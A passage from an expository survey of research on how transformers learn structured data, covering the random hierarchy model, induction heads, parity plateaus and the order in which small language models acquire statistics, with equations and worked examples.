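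In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) removed correlations above a chosen level of the tree that generates the data, and compared transformers trained with different amounts of this filtering. The networks came close to the exact method for inferring hidden symbols. During training, they learned correlations at increasing distances, one level of the hierarchy at a time.

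### How many examples does a hierarchy require?

In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) derived an explanation of why a manageable number of examples is enough to learn the random hierarchy model, a family of very regular grammars. The root of each tree is one of $n_c$ class labels, and the network has to predict the label from the string at the bottom. Every level below the root has its own vocabulary of $v$ symbols. Each symbol, including the label, has $m$ equally likely rules that replace it with $s$ symbols from the next level. After $L$ rounds of replacement, the string has $d = s^L$ tokens. The rules are random, except that no two symbols share an expansion, so each string has only one label.

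Suppose one rule turns the hidden symbol A into "xy" and another turns it into "zx". The two pairs are then synonyms, because swapping one for the other never changes the label. A network that recognised all synonyms could replace each group of $s$ tokens with its hidden symbol. This would shrink the string from $s^L$ symbols to $s^{L-1}$, and repeating it $L$ times would recover the label.

The network can find synonyms through their correlations with the label. Because the rules are random, "xy" at a given place in the string is somewhat more common under some labels than others. "zx" at that place correlates with the labels in exactly the same way, because both come from A and the label affects them only through A. The pattern is detectable once it is larger than the sampling noise.

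First, consider its size. For one label and one place in the string, there are $m^L$ ways to make the $L$ choices that lead from the label down to a group of tokens. They are spread over $mv$ possible groups, so a given group is the outcome of about $m^L/(mv)$ of them. If we treat the choices as independent, this number varies from group to group by a relative amount of

$$\text{signal} \approx \left(\frac{m^L}{mv}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

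In a training set of $P$ strings, about $P/(n_c m v)$ have both a given label and a given group at that place. Counts of this size have a relative error of

$$\text{noise} \approx \left(\frac{P}{n_c m v}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

The two are equal when

$$P^* \approx n_c\, m^L,$$

and the vocabulary size cancels out. The lowest level is the hardest. Once the network has replaced the groups with their hidden symbols, the problem has one level fewer and needs only $n_c m^{L-1}$ examples, which the training set already contains. Cagnetta and colleagues did find that networks learned the synonyms of all levels at about the same training set size, with higher levels appearing in later layers.

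Take $n_c = m = v = 8$, $s = 2$ and $L = 3$. Strings have eight tokens, and the number of possible inputs is

$$n_c\, m^{(d-1)/(s-1)} = 8 \times 8^7 = 16{,}777{,}216.$$

The formula gives $P^* = 8 \times 8^3 = 4{,}096$, or about one in every 4,000 possible inputs. At this size, each combination of label and token pair occurs about eight times at a given place, with an error of roughly 35%, which is about as large as the differences between pairs. With one more level, the required number rises to 32,768 and the number of possible inputs to $2.8 \times 10^{14}$.

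In the experiments, deep convolutional networks needed close to $n_c m^L$ examples to reach a tenth of the error of random guessing, over a range of depths and vocabulary sizes. Two-layer networks needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs, which grows exponentially with the length of the string. Deep networks trained in a way that kept their features almost fixed did just as badly, so the network has to learn new features as well as be deep.

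Cagnetta and colleagues also built a version of the task with the same kind of hierarchy but no correlation between groups of tokens and labels. On this version, even deep networks whose layers matched the tree scored close to random guessing, in some cases after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. The hierarchy therefore made learning easy only because it produced such correlations.

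The argument mainly explains generalisation, but it also says something about optimisation. For a simplified two-layer network that sees a single group $\mu$ of tokens, the first step of gradient descent changes the response of hidden unit $h$ by an amount proportional to

$$\sum_{\alpha} a_{h,\alpha}\left(\frac{N(\mu,\alpha)}{P} - \frac{1}{n_c}\,\frac{N(\mu)}{P}\right),$$

where $N(\mu,\alpha)$ counts the training strings with that group and label $\alpha$, $N(\mu)$ counts those with the group under any label, and the $a_{h,\alpha}$ are fixed random weights. The gradient is itself a comparison of counts, so synonyms get nearly the same update once the counts are accurate enough. For a deep network trained over many steps, the evidence that this happens comes from experiments.

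### Transformers against convolutional networks

*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) compared convolutional networks with transformers on a version of the task closer to language modelling, in which the network predicts the last token of a string from all the others. The network has to use correlations between the last token and groups of earlier ones, because there is no label.

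These correlations weaken with every link on the path through the tree. A group one level further away adds two links, one going up to the shared ancestor and one coming down, and each link multiplies the number of examples required by $m$. A convolutional network can save the second link. Once its filter, which is the same at every position, has identified synonyms near the last token, it recognises them everywhere, and can correlate the last token directly with hidden symbols. To uncover the structure up to level $\ell$, the theory requires

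$$P_\ell^{\text{transformer}} \approx \frac{v\,m^{2\ell+1}}{1-f}, \qquad P_\ell^{\text{conv}} \approx \frac{v\,m^{\ell+2}}{1-f},$$

where $f = m/v^{s-1}$ is the share of all possible groups that the grammar uses. With $v = 16$, $m = 4$ and $s = 2$, both kinds of network need about 1,400 strings for the first level. The second takes a transformer about 22,000 and a convolutional network 5,500, and the third takes them 350,000 and 22,000.

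In the experiments, the loss of both networks fell in steps, each ending near the lowest loss possible with a context of 1, 3, 7 or 15 preceding tokens. These steps are the origin of the prediction horizon, which the later theory estimates from real text without assuming a grammar. For the parameters above, the loss in excess of the minimum should fall as $P^{-1/2}$ for transformers and $P^{-1}$ for convolutional networks, and the measured curves agreed well with these predictions.

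Cagnetta and colleagues also trained networks with local filters that differed between positions. These networks learned the first two steps about as early as the convolutional network but learned the later ones late, like the transformer. This suggests that the convolutional network's advantage came from using the same filter at every position. However, the researchers had designed the convolutional network to fit the tree, with each filter covering exactly one group. Real sentences do not divide into equal groups, so this result does not imply that convolutional networks would beat transformers on English.

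They also checked what the transformer had learned to represent. Replacing a hidden symbol changed the network's final vectors markedly, but keeping the symbol and replacing only the tokens below it with a synonym left the vectors nearly the same. The theory predicts this result for a network that has inferred the symbol.

### When word order and structure both fit

In the random hierarchy model, no simpler rule competes with the hierarchy, but English sentences often fit two rules. To turn "The dog will bark" into the question "Will the dog bark?", a learner could move the first auxiliary verb to the front (a word-order rule) or move the auxiliary of the main clause (a structural rule). "The dog will chase the cat that can swim" does not distinguish the rules, because "will" is both the first auxiliary and the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different questions for "The dog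 that can swim will bark". The word-order rule gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?", and the structural rule gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?"

McCoy and colleagues turned this into a test in 2020. The training questions fitted both rules, and the test sentences showed which one a network had adopted. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) recounts that standard recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time, did not learn the structural rule, but networks given a syntax tree with each sentence did. Early studies of transformers were also discouraging.

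Length of training explains part of this. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty and colleagues (2023) kept training transformers long after their accuracy on familiar kinds of sentences had levelled off. Many of the models began to follow the structural rule only during this extra training, so an experimenter who stopped at the plateau would have concluded that they do not learn it. Models of medium depth did better than very shallow or very deep ones.

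The training objective also affects whether a model learns the structural rule. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja et al., 2024) compared five objectives on transformers trained from scratch. Models trained to predict every token, as ordinary language models are, consistently adopted the structural rule, while models trained only to produce the question from the statement often did not. A plausible reason is that predicting the statement itself rewards knowledge of its structure.

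Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, attribute the choice of rule mainly to the training sentences. Besides questions, the training data for this test include statements that the model only has to repeat. Statements with an extra clause in the middle, such as "The dog that can swim will bark", favoured the structural rule, although the model never saw such sentences turned into questions. Statements with the extra clause at the end favoured the word-order rule. With intermediate mixtures, models that differed only in their random seed learned different rules, and training was often unstable. A single run on such data is therefore weak evidence of which rule transformers tend to learn.

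Together, these experiments are evidence against transformers having a strong built-in preference for structure. They can acquire one with enough training on data that favour it. Simple language may help, since *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* cites a 2023 finding that models learned structural rules more readily when their training began with child-directed speech.

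### Uneven rules and real language

Real language violates nearly every assumption of the random hierarchy model. Its syntax trees vary in shape, some rules are thousands of times more common than others, and many sentences have more than one reading. It is also not strictly context-free. In 1985 the linguist Stuart Shieber showed that Swiss German pairs verbs with their objects in a crossing order that no context-free grammar can generate.

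The formula $n_c m^L$ has hardly been tested on real data. For CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, Cagnetta and colleagues assumed three levels and 5 to 15 rules per symbol, which gives between 1,250 and 33,750 training examples. Modern networks do need a number of examples in this range, but the range is wide and the inputs to the formula are guesses.

The shape of the trees seems to be the smallest problem. Allen-Zhu and Li tried 15 more grammars in which some branches were shorter than others, and models of the same size learned them well. The theory in *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) still assumes that all branches are equally long.

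Uneven rule frequencies are a more serious difficulty. When Allen-Zhu and Li derived their grammar from the Penn Treebank, they left out all rules that occurred fewer than 50 times, partly because rare rules require larger models and longer training. Tiny models learn the resulting grammar easily, but it contains only common constructions. The theory predicts a single threshold because it assumes that all rules are equally common. Cagnetta and colleagues expect several thresholds when rule frequencies differ. Other researchers have studied this question with a different formal language.

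Work by Schulz and colleagues from 2025 also casts doubt on the idea that transformers learn a grammar's levels in order. According to Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, transformers trained on probabilistic context-free grammars improved on all parts of the grammar in parallel and had trouble with deep recursion. The sharp learning steps seen with the random hierarchy model may therefore result from that model's regularity.

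Rohweder and colleagues asked whether hierarchical data produce the same internal mechanisms as real text. They trained one transformer on text from a grammar whose rules may depend on neighbouring symbols, and another on text in which each token depends only on the few before it. They compared both with OLMo-1B, an open model trained on natural language. Unlike the other model, the grammar-trained model developed three features also present in OLMo-1B, including attention heads that copy from earlier text.

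These two artificial texts may differ in more than hierarchy, so Rohweder and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with closely matched data. In that experiment, one hidden variable applied to the whole sequence and another to each segment, and removing the sequence-wide variable made the mechanisms much weaker. This two-level hierarchy resembles a story with a topic and several scenes more than the syntax of a sentence. The result supports the idea that hidden causes shared by distant parts of a text are important, but it provides little evidence about nested phrases.

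Rohweder and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Hu and colleagues that is more directly connected to natural language. Hu and colleagues trained models on a hierarchical formal language and then on natural language, and found that training on the formal language improved the models' grammatical generalisation in natural language.

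## Induction heads: how attention learns to copy from context

A grammar's rules are the same in every training string, but a story also has patterns of its own. If "Dursley" came after "Mrs" twice on the first page, it will probably come after the next "Mrs" too, and a model could not predict this from general knowledge of English. In-context learning is the use of such information from the current text without any change to the model's parameters. Its best-understood mechanism is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

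### A circuit with two heads

Suppose a text consists of a start marker and the tokens A B C A, and the model should predict B. An attention head at the last position has to copy the earlier B, which is the right token only because it comes after an A. In a one-layer transformer, the key at each position depends only on the token there and its position, so no query can pick out "the token after an A", and the model needs a second layer.

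Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, give an explicit construction. They divide each vector in the residual stream into three slots, for the position's own token, the token before it, and the prediction. The first-layer head ignores the content of the text. At every position it attends to the position just before and copies the token it finds there into the second slot:

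| | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own token | – | A | B | C | A |
| Previous token | – | start | A | B | C |

The second-layer head takes its query from the first slot and its keys from the second. At position 4 the query is A, and the only matching key is at position 2. If a match scores 5 and each of the other four positions scores 0, position 2 gets a weight of $e^5/(e^5+4)$, or about 0.97. The head then copies that position's own token, B, into the prediction slot.

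The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore tests for induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and raises that following token's score.

### Sudden formation in language models

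Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion training tokens. By 5 billion it had reached roughly 0.4, and it stayed there at every model size. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve has a bump there too. One-layer models did not form induction heads or show the improvement.

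On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because they now predicted "Dursley" after "Mrs".

The coincidence in time could have a common cause, for example if the layers first learn to work together at this point, which would help other mechanisms as well. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous position's key, which made the first head unnecessary. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. When they removed induction heads from small models without feed-forward layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared. For their largest models they had only correlations, based on about 15 saved copies per run.

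### From single tokens to pairs

In ordinary text, copying overlaps with many other patterns. Edelman and colleagues isolated it with Markov chains, in which each token depends only on the one before. They generated each training sequence from a new random table of transition probabilities, so the model had to estimate the table from the sequence itself. Most experiments used two or three symbols and 100 tokens per sequence.

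Suppose symbol $i$ has occurred $N_i$ times with a known successor, and $c_{ij}$ of those successors were $j$. With $k$ symbols and all transition tables equally likely, the best estimate of the probability that $j$ comes next is

$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}.$$

If there are two symbols and 15 of the 20 successors were $j$, the estimate is 16/22, or about 0.73. An induction head can come close to this estimate by averaging over all earlier matches instead of copying from just one. Edelman and colleagues call this version a statistical induction head.

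The two-layer models began by assigning equal probability to every symbol. They soon learned to predict each symbol according to its overall frequency in the sequence, then hardly improved for a long time. The loss then dropped quickly as they switched to using statistics of symbol pairs. Ten runs with different random seeds went through the same stages, although the drops came at different times. One-layer models never learned to use more than single-symbol frequencies, even with eight times as much training.

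The single-symbol solution seems to delay the better one, which uses pair statistics. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on sequences in which overall frequencies carried no information, the models learned pair statistics much sooner, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. This is not conclusive, because the new training data may also have made the pairs easier to learn. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a similar plateau on a different task, where accuracy stayed near 50% and then jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed. After the jump, the model also handled examples and labels it had never seen.

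### Proofs that gradient descent finds the circuit

Several proofs show how gradient descent can learn this circuit in simplified models, even though each head is useless without the other.

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, generated sequences of characters with pair frequencies taken from Shakespeare. Within each sequence, a few trigger characters were each always followed by the same character, but these successors were chosen anew for every sequence. When the triggers were the same characters in every sequence, two-layer transformers predicted the successors with over 99% accuracy after their first occurrence, while one-layer models reached about 55%.

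Their analysis treats a matrix of parameters as an associative memory. If the vectors $u_i$ are nearly perpendicular, as random vectors with many entries are, the matrix

$$W = \sum_i v_i u_i^\top$$

turns each $u_i$ into approximately its partner $v_i$. In a simplified transformer, three matrices have to store such pairs. One links each position to the previous one, another matches a trigger with its earlier occurrence, and the third turns the token the head has fetched into a prediction.

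Gradient descent learned these matrices in reverse order, starting with the output matrix. When Bietti and colleagues froze the output matrix, the other two learned nothing. The output matrix could learn while attention was still uniform, because the right successor always occurs earlier in the sequence and is therefore more common there than in other sequences. Once the output matrix has learned, the matching matrix gets a useful gradient, and then the previous-token matrix does. Bietti and colleagues prove that one gradient step on each matrix, in this order, is enough to learn them in an idealised setting with unlimited data and fixed random embeddings.

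Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, follow many steps of training instead of three. In their task, each token depends on at most one earlier token, its parent, which need not be the one directly before it. The transformer has to discover which position is the parent of which. Leaving aside small errors and the effect of the softmax, the gradient pushes the first layer to attend from position $i$ to position $j$ with a strength proportional to

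$$\beta_0\left(\mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_{s,s'} \frac{\pi(s'\mid s)}{\mu_\pi(s')}\,\Pr(x_j=s,\;x_i=s')\right]-1\right),$$

where $\pi$ contains the transition probabilities, $\mu_\pi$ the long-run frequencies of the symbols, and $\beta_0$ is the initial strength of the second layer. For the true parent, the expression in brackets is a measure of the mutual information between the two tokens. Other tokens affect token $i$ only through the parent or share a more distant ancestor with it. By the data processing inequality, information cannot increase along such a chain, so the parent gets the strongest push.

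For example, if a two-symbol Markov chain repeats its last symbol with probability $a$, the expression for a token $n$ places back equals $\lambda^{n+1}$, where $\lambda = 2a-1$. With $a = 0.9$, it is 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41 at distances 1, 2 and 3. If $a$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across sequences, the averages at distances 1 to 5 are 1/3, 0, 1/5, 0 and 1/7. The averages at even distances are zero because the positive values from chains that tend to repeat cancel the negative values from chains that tend to alternate.

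Edelman and colleagues derived the same alternation for their own simplified model and then found it in real transformers. Shortly before the second drop in loss, first-layer attention was stronger at odd distances, although only distance 1 is useful. This is unusually good evidence that a calculation for a simplified model describes part of what happens in a real one.

In three analyses of how induction heads form, the previous-token head can learn only once the matching head has begun to work. Nichani and colleagues train the first layer before the second, which seems to contradict the order that Bietti and colleagues found, but their second layer starts as a weak version of the right solution, with strength $\beta_0$. If $\beta_0$ were zero, the first layer would have no gradient. Edelman and colleagues likewise found that the first gradient step moves their second layer towards the solution,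 and that the first layer starts to favour the previous token only at the second step.

The proofs explain why optimisation succeeds, but only under strong assumptions. All three use unlimited data and fix much of the network in advance. Nichani and colleagues train the remaining two matrices one after the other, and leave open how several heads come to divide the work when a token has more than one parent. Edelman and colleagues cover two symbols and two gradient steps, and change the training sequences before the second step. Nichani and colleagues also prove that their trained model generalises to transition tables unlike those in training, provided that no transition is too rare. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that Edelman and colleagues did not test this kind of generalisation.

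Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer can represent the right counting rule even when each token depends on several before it. In the experiments of Edelman and colleagues, single-headed models without feed-forward layers never learned statistics involving more than two tokens. However, the 2025 paper's proof about gradient descent covers only dependence on one previous token, and assumes that most of the network's parameters are already close to their best values.

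Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, prove that the training of a modified transformer stays within a 19-dimensional part of its parameter space. In their experiments, three of these dimensions accounted for the appearance of the induction head. The training time this required grew with the square of the context length. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) takes the previous-token layer as given and analyses how two second-layer heads learn to search a graph, one by moving forward and the other by backtracking.

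### Transplanting attention patterns

These theories concern networks built for analysis, but Baherwani and colleagues looked for a similar bottleneck in the Pythia language models. Besides the repeated list of numbers, they tested whether the models could complete a word that had occurred earlier in the text, continue a numbered list, and name the right person in a sentence about John and Mary. They used a single prompt for each ability and looked for the first saved copy of the model that gave the correct next token the highest probability. The copies are 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step training run.

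As with the repeated list, models of the same size learned these abilities at very different training steps. Even small models learned early to complete a repeated word, but many models about the size of the smallest GPT-2 never learned to name the right person.

To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first successful checkpoint with the one saved just before it. They ran the prompt through the successful checkpoint and recorded where each head attended. Then they imposed these attention patterns on the earlier checkpoint, one head at a time, leaving its parameters unchanged, and measured how much the probability of the right token rose. Imposing the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects together removed most of the difference between the two checkpoints, and imposing fewer had a smaller effect. On the repeated list, the important heads included one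 that attended to the previous token and one that copied, as in the two-layer circuit.

The experiment shows that the earlier copy could already use the right information but could not locate it. It does not show that the transplant gave the model a general ability, because the patterns specified where to attend in one particular prompt, and the researchers had chosen the heads for their effect on that prompt. For the repetition task in the largest models, they also compared the sets of 16 heads for different prompts. Two sets shared about 6 heads on average, several times more than expected by chance, so the prompts relied partly on the same mechanism. But models learned different prompts at different times, so the probability averaged over many prompts would rise more gradually than the probability on any one of them.

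### Why sparse parity produces a plateau

Baherwani and colleagues needed artificial data to vary how hard a pattern is to find. In their 32-bit strings, each output bit is the parity of three random bits (1 if an odd number of them are 1s). During one of the sudden drops in loss, two of the transformer's eight heads switched from attending almost uniformly to attending to the three correct positions for one output bit. The researchers then varied the length of the random part and the number of relevant bits.

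| Random bits | Relevant bits | Possible subsets | Result within 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 560 | learned in jumps |
| 16 | 8 | 12,870 | almost no progress |
| 32 | 1 | 32 | learned |
| 32 | 16 | 601,080,390 | not learned |
| 32 | 32 | 1 | learned |

When they raised the attention scores of the correct positions, even the task with 8 of 16 bits took fewer than 1,000 steps.

The properties of parity suggest an explanation for the plateau, which Baherwani and colleagues do not derive mathematically. If each 0 is written as $+1$ and each 1 as $-1$, the output is the product of the relevant bits, $y = x_a x_b x_c$. Someone who knows $x_a$ and $x_b$ but not $x_c$ still has a 50% chance of guessing $y$, so finding two of the three bits does not lower the loss.

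At the start, attention is nearly uniform, so a head passes on little more than the number of 1s. This number is equally informative about all 560 possible triples, so the best prediction from it has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{560}$, or about 0.04, with the right answer, and would lower the loss by about 0.001 bits. With 8 relevant bits out of 16, the correlation is at most 0.009, and with 16 out of 32 it is 0.00004.

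There is still a small gradient in the right direction. If a head gives weight $w_i$ to bit $i$, a feed-forward layer can approximate the cube of the head's output,

$$\left(\sum_i w_i x_i\right)^3 = 6\,w_a w_b w_c\,x_a x_b x_c + \text{terms uncorrelated with } y.$$

With uniform weights of 1/16, the useful coefficient is 0.0015. The gradient for $w_a$ is proportional to $w_b w_c$, so each relevant weight grows slowly until the others have grown. If all three weights double, the coefficient becomes eight times as large. Learning therefore speeds up, and the loss curve looks like a plateau followed by a drop.

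This argument also fits the two cases that models could learn with 32 bits. A single relevant bit correlates directly with the output, and if all the bits are relevant, the initial uniform attention is already correct. But the number of subsets doesn't fully explain the failures. There are 496 ways to choose 2 bits out of 32, fewer than the 560 ways to choose 3 out of 16, yet Baherwani and colleagues list only the cases with one and all 32 relevant bits as exceptions to the general failure. The longer strings also require attention patterns for 32 outputs instead of 16.

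Longer inputs can slow learning even when the pattern is simple. In another task, each new cell depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row, and the model had to infer the rule from earlier rows. Training plateaus lasted longer as the rows grew, and with 512 cells per row the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased the model towards the relevant positions, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at every length.

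Adding heads helped on both tasks, perhaps because each one is another chance to find the right pattern. MLP-Mixer, a network that learns fixed weights for combining positions, learned the parity task about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the task with rows of cells. Part of the difficulty of the parity task therefore comes from how transformers learn attention.

### From parity to ordinary text

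Parity is an extreme case because partial knowledge is useless, whereas in ordinary text it usually helps. A model can lower its loss by learning which words are common, then which words often follow each other. The Markov-chain models also improved before they had induction heads. Once the matching head has begun to work, the previous token gives a clear learning signal, so gradient descent does not have to search through hundreds of subsets without guidance. The two heads' dependence on each other better explains the plateau before induction heads form, perhaps together with a tendency to learn simpler solutions.

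One part of the parity argument probably does carry over, which is that several components have to develop together and each gets a weak gradient while the others are missing. The Pythia transplants support this for a few simple abilities. Baherwani and colleagues caution that their artificial tasks require attention to fixed positions, whereas an induction head chooses positions by content. They also caution that all their Pythia models have fewer than a billion parameters. The data also affect the timing. Bietti and colleagues found that induction heads formed more slowly when there were few triggers or only rare ones, so an ability that few sentences require may appear late even if its attention pattern is simple.

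If finding attention patterns is the bottleneck, training first on other data that require them should help. Baherwani and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters on artificial bracket sequences or rows of cells before training them on ordinary text. The models then learned to complete a repeated word earlier, even counting the extra training, but did not consistently learn to continue a numbered list earlier. This is weak evidence because the experiment used only four random initialisations and the results differed greatly between runs.

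## The order in which a small language model learns

A language model first learns how common each token is, then which tokens tend to follow which, then longer sequences, and only later how to copy from context. It already predicts text fairly well by the time it forms induction heads, which do this copying. There are two main explanations for this order. One, from the theory of deep linear networks, is that gradient descent learns strong patterns sooner than weak ones. The other, from singular learning theory, is that simple solutions are favoured while data are scarce, and more complex ones replace them as the data grow.

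### Tests on artificial text

*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) reports a similar order in image classifiers. Early in training, the networks relied on average pixel values and on how pairs of pixels vary together. They used more complicated statistics only later. For text, the corresponding statistics are the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and longer n-grams.

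Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, proved this correspondence and used it to find out which statistics language models rely on at each point in training. They counted the tokens and pairs of adjacent tokens in the Pythia models' training text and generated two kinds of artificial text from the counts. In the first, each token was drawn independently according to its frequency. The second was a Markov chain that also reproduced the pair frequencies. They measured the loss on both for Pythia models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters, using copies saved during training.

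The loss on the single-token text reached its lowest point before the loss on the pair text did. Both low points came between steps 64 and 256, and both losses then rose until about step 1,024 because the model was learning patterns that these texts lack. A model that has learned that "of" rarely follows "the" makes confident predictions that are often wrong in text where the tokens are independent. Similarly, a model that uses longer sequences makes mistakes on text that has only pair statistics. The curves hardly depended on the random seed.

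Later in training, the losses on the artificial text fell again. In the largest model, the loss was lower towards the end of each artificial sequence than near its beginning, which suggests that the model was inferring the unusual statistics from the context. For the pair text, this happened only after step 8,000. In smaller models, the loss eventually rose again. Belrose and colleagues speculate that these models lack the capacity to keep the early statistics alongside the later ones.

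A longer n-gram involves more tokens and also covers a greater distance. But in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) varied only the number of tokens that interact. A two-token interaction is a preference for certain pairs of tokens, however far apart they are. A three-token interaction is a preference for certain combinations of three tokens that no sum of pair preferences can express. They trained a four-block transformer to fill in hidden tokens in WikiText using the text on both sides, and tested it on "clones" of WikiText, artificial versions that contain interactions only up to a chosen number of tokens.

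For about 20 passes through the training data, the loss was nearly the same on all the clones. After about 60 passes, the loss stopped improving on the simpler clones but kept falling on the most complex one. Rende and colleagues report the same order for TinyStories and for models that predict the next token. All five runs behind the WikiText result started from the same parameters, so they don't show how much the timing varies with the starting point.

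Neither experiment shows that networks learn simple patterns first because they are simple. A pair of tokens is at least as common as any longer sequence that contains it, so a network that learned frequent patterns first would progress in a similar order. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on training dynamics, raises this possibility. It also cites Chang and Bergen (2025), who found a small subnetwork for pair statistics inside language models early in training.

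### Stages in a two-layer model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for stages in training before choosing which abilities to test. They trained a transformer with two attention layers, no feed-forward layers and about 3 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large public text collection. At many points in training, they estimated the local learning coefficient, a measure of the model's effective complexity. They smoothed the resulting curve and marked a stage boundary wherever it briefly flattened. They then measured what had changed between the boundaries.

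| Training steps | What changed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned pair statistics | Its predictions came closest to the pair frequencies at the end of this stage, within 0.3 nats of the lowest possible loss |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to use position | The loss on common sequences fell relative to other text, and removing the position information began to raise the loss |
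| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form | Two first-layer heads attended more to the preceding token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed | Two second-layer heads attended to the token after an earlier match, and the model got better at using context |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found | – |

The final change was more gradual inside the network than in its output. During the second stage, the heads that would later form the copying circuit were starting to use the same part of the residual stream, before their attention patterns or the model's output had changed measurably.

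Runs with other random seeds had similar stage boundaries, so the stages are unlikely to be an accident of one run. However, the match between stages and abilities depends on what the researchers chose to measure, and the last stage may contain a change they had no test for.

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to infer a linear rule from numerical examples in its context. This model too first learned the best prediction possible without context, and then learned to use the examples.

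### Strong patterns first

In work published between 2013 and 2019, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli worked out exactly how a simple network changes during training. The network multiplies its input by one matrix and the result by another, with no attention or other nonlinear steps. Together, the two matrices can compute only what a single matrix could, but they learn differently because each matrix's gradient depends on the other matrix.

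The correlations between inputs and outputs can be split into separate patterns, each linking a weighted group of inputs to a weighted group of outputs. A pattern's strength $s$ is a singular value of the table of correlations. Let $u$ and $v$ be the weights with which the two layers pass on one pattern, so that the network reproduces it with strength $a = uv$. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the loss is the squared error, gradient descent with small steps follows

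$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = v\,(s-uv), \qquad \tau\frac{dv}{dt} = u\,(s-uv),$$

where $\tau$ is inversely proportional to the learning rate. If $u$ and $v$ start out equal, they stay equal, and the strength of the pattern in the network obeys

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s-a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0},$$

where $a_0$ is the strength at the start. Growth is slow at first because each layer receives only a weak signal through the other. It then speeds up, and stops when $a$ reaches $s$. On a graph, this is an S-curve. The pattern reaches half its final strength at

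$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right).$$

Apart from the logarithm, this time is proportional to $1/s$. With $a_0 = 10^{-6}$, a pattern of strength 4 is half learned at $1.9\tau$ and one of strength 1 at $6.9\tau$, which is about 3.6 times as long. This ratio approaches 4 as the starting weights shrink. The weaker pattern stays below 10% of its final strength until $5.8\tau$, then rises from 10% to 90% in only $2.2\tau$, so its learning looks like a plateau followed by a jump.

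The order and the apparent suddenness both come from multiplying the weights of two layers, which start small. With a single matrix, the equation would be $\tau\, da/dt = s - a$, and every pattern would reach half its strength after about $0.7\tau$, without any plateau.

*Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience* (Jones and McClelland, 2025) tested the theory on a one-layer transformer with a single attention head. The model trained on 92 three-word sentences about eight plants and animals (for example, "robin can fly"), and had to predict the third word from the first two. It first learned what usually follows "can" or "has", ignoring the plant or animal. Information about the second word passes through only two matrices, while information about the first passes through four.

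Next, the model learned to tell plants from animals, then trees from flowers, and finally oak from pine. Stronger patterns reached half their final strength sooner, as in the linear network, although the transformer had a softmax output and a different loss. The theory also explains why the probability of "leaves" after "pine has" rose before it fell, even though the pine is the only plant in the data without leaves. The model had learned what plants have in common before it learned how oak and pine differ.

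However, the attention head hardly learned where to attend. Its query and key matrices barely changed, and it kept dividing its attention about equally between the two words. When Jones and McClelland fixed the attention at one half for each word and left out the feed-forward layer, the learning curves were almost the same. Their result therefore extends the linear theory to a transformer whose attention head, unlike an induction head, doesn't need to choose between positions.

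### The first steps on real text

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, include the query and key matrices in their analysis and use the statistics of natural text. They study transformers with any number of attention layers, up to a limit that depends on the context length, but no feed-forward layers. All parameters start near zero. After $k$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the output matrix $W_O$ and the value matrices $V$ are approximately

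$$W_O \approx k\eta\, B, \qquad V \approx \frac{k(k-1)}{2}\,\eta^2\,\Phi^\top B^\top,$$

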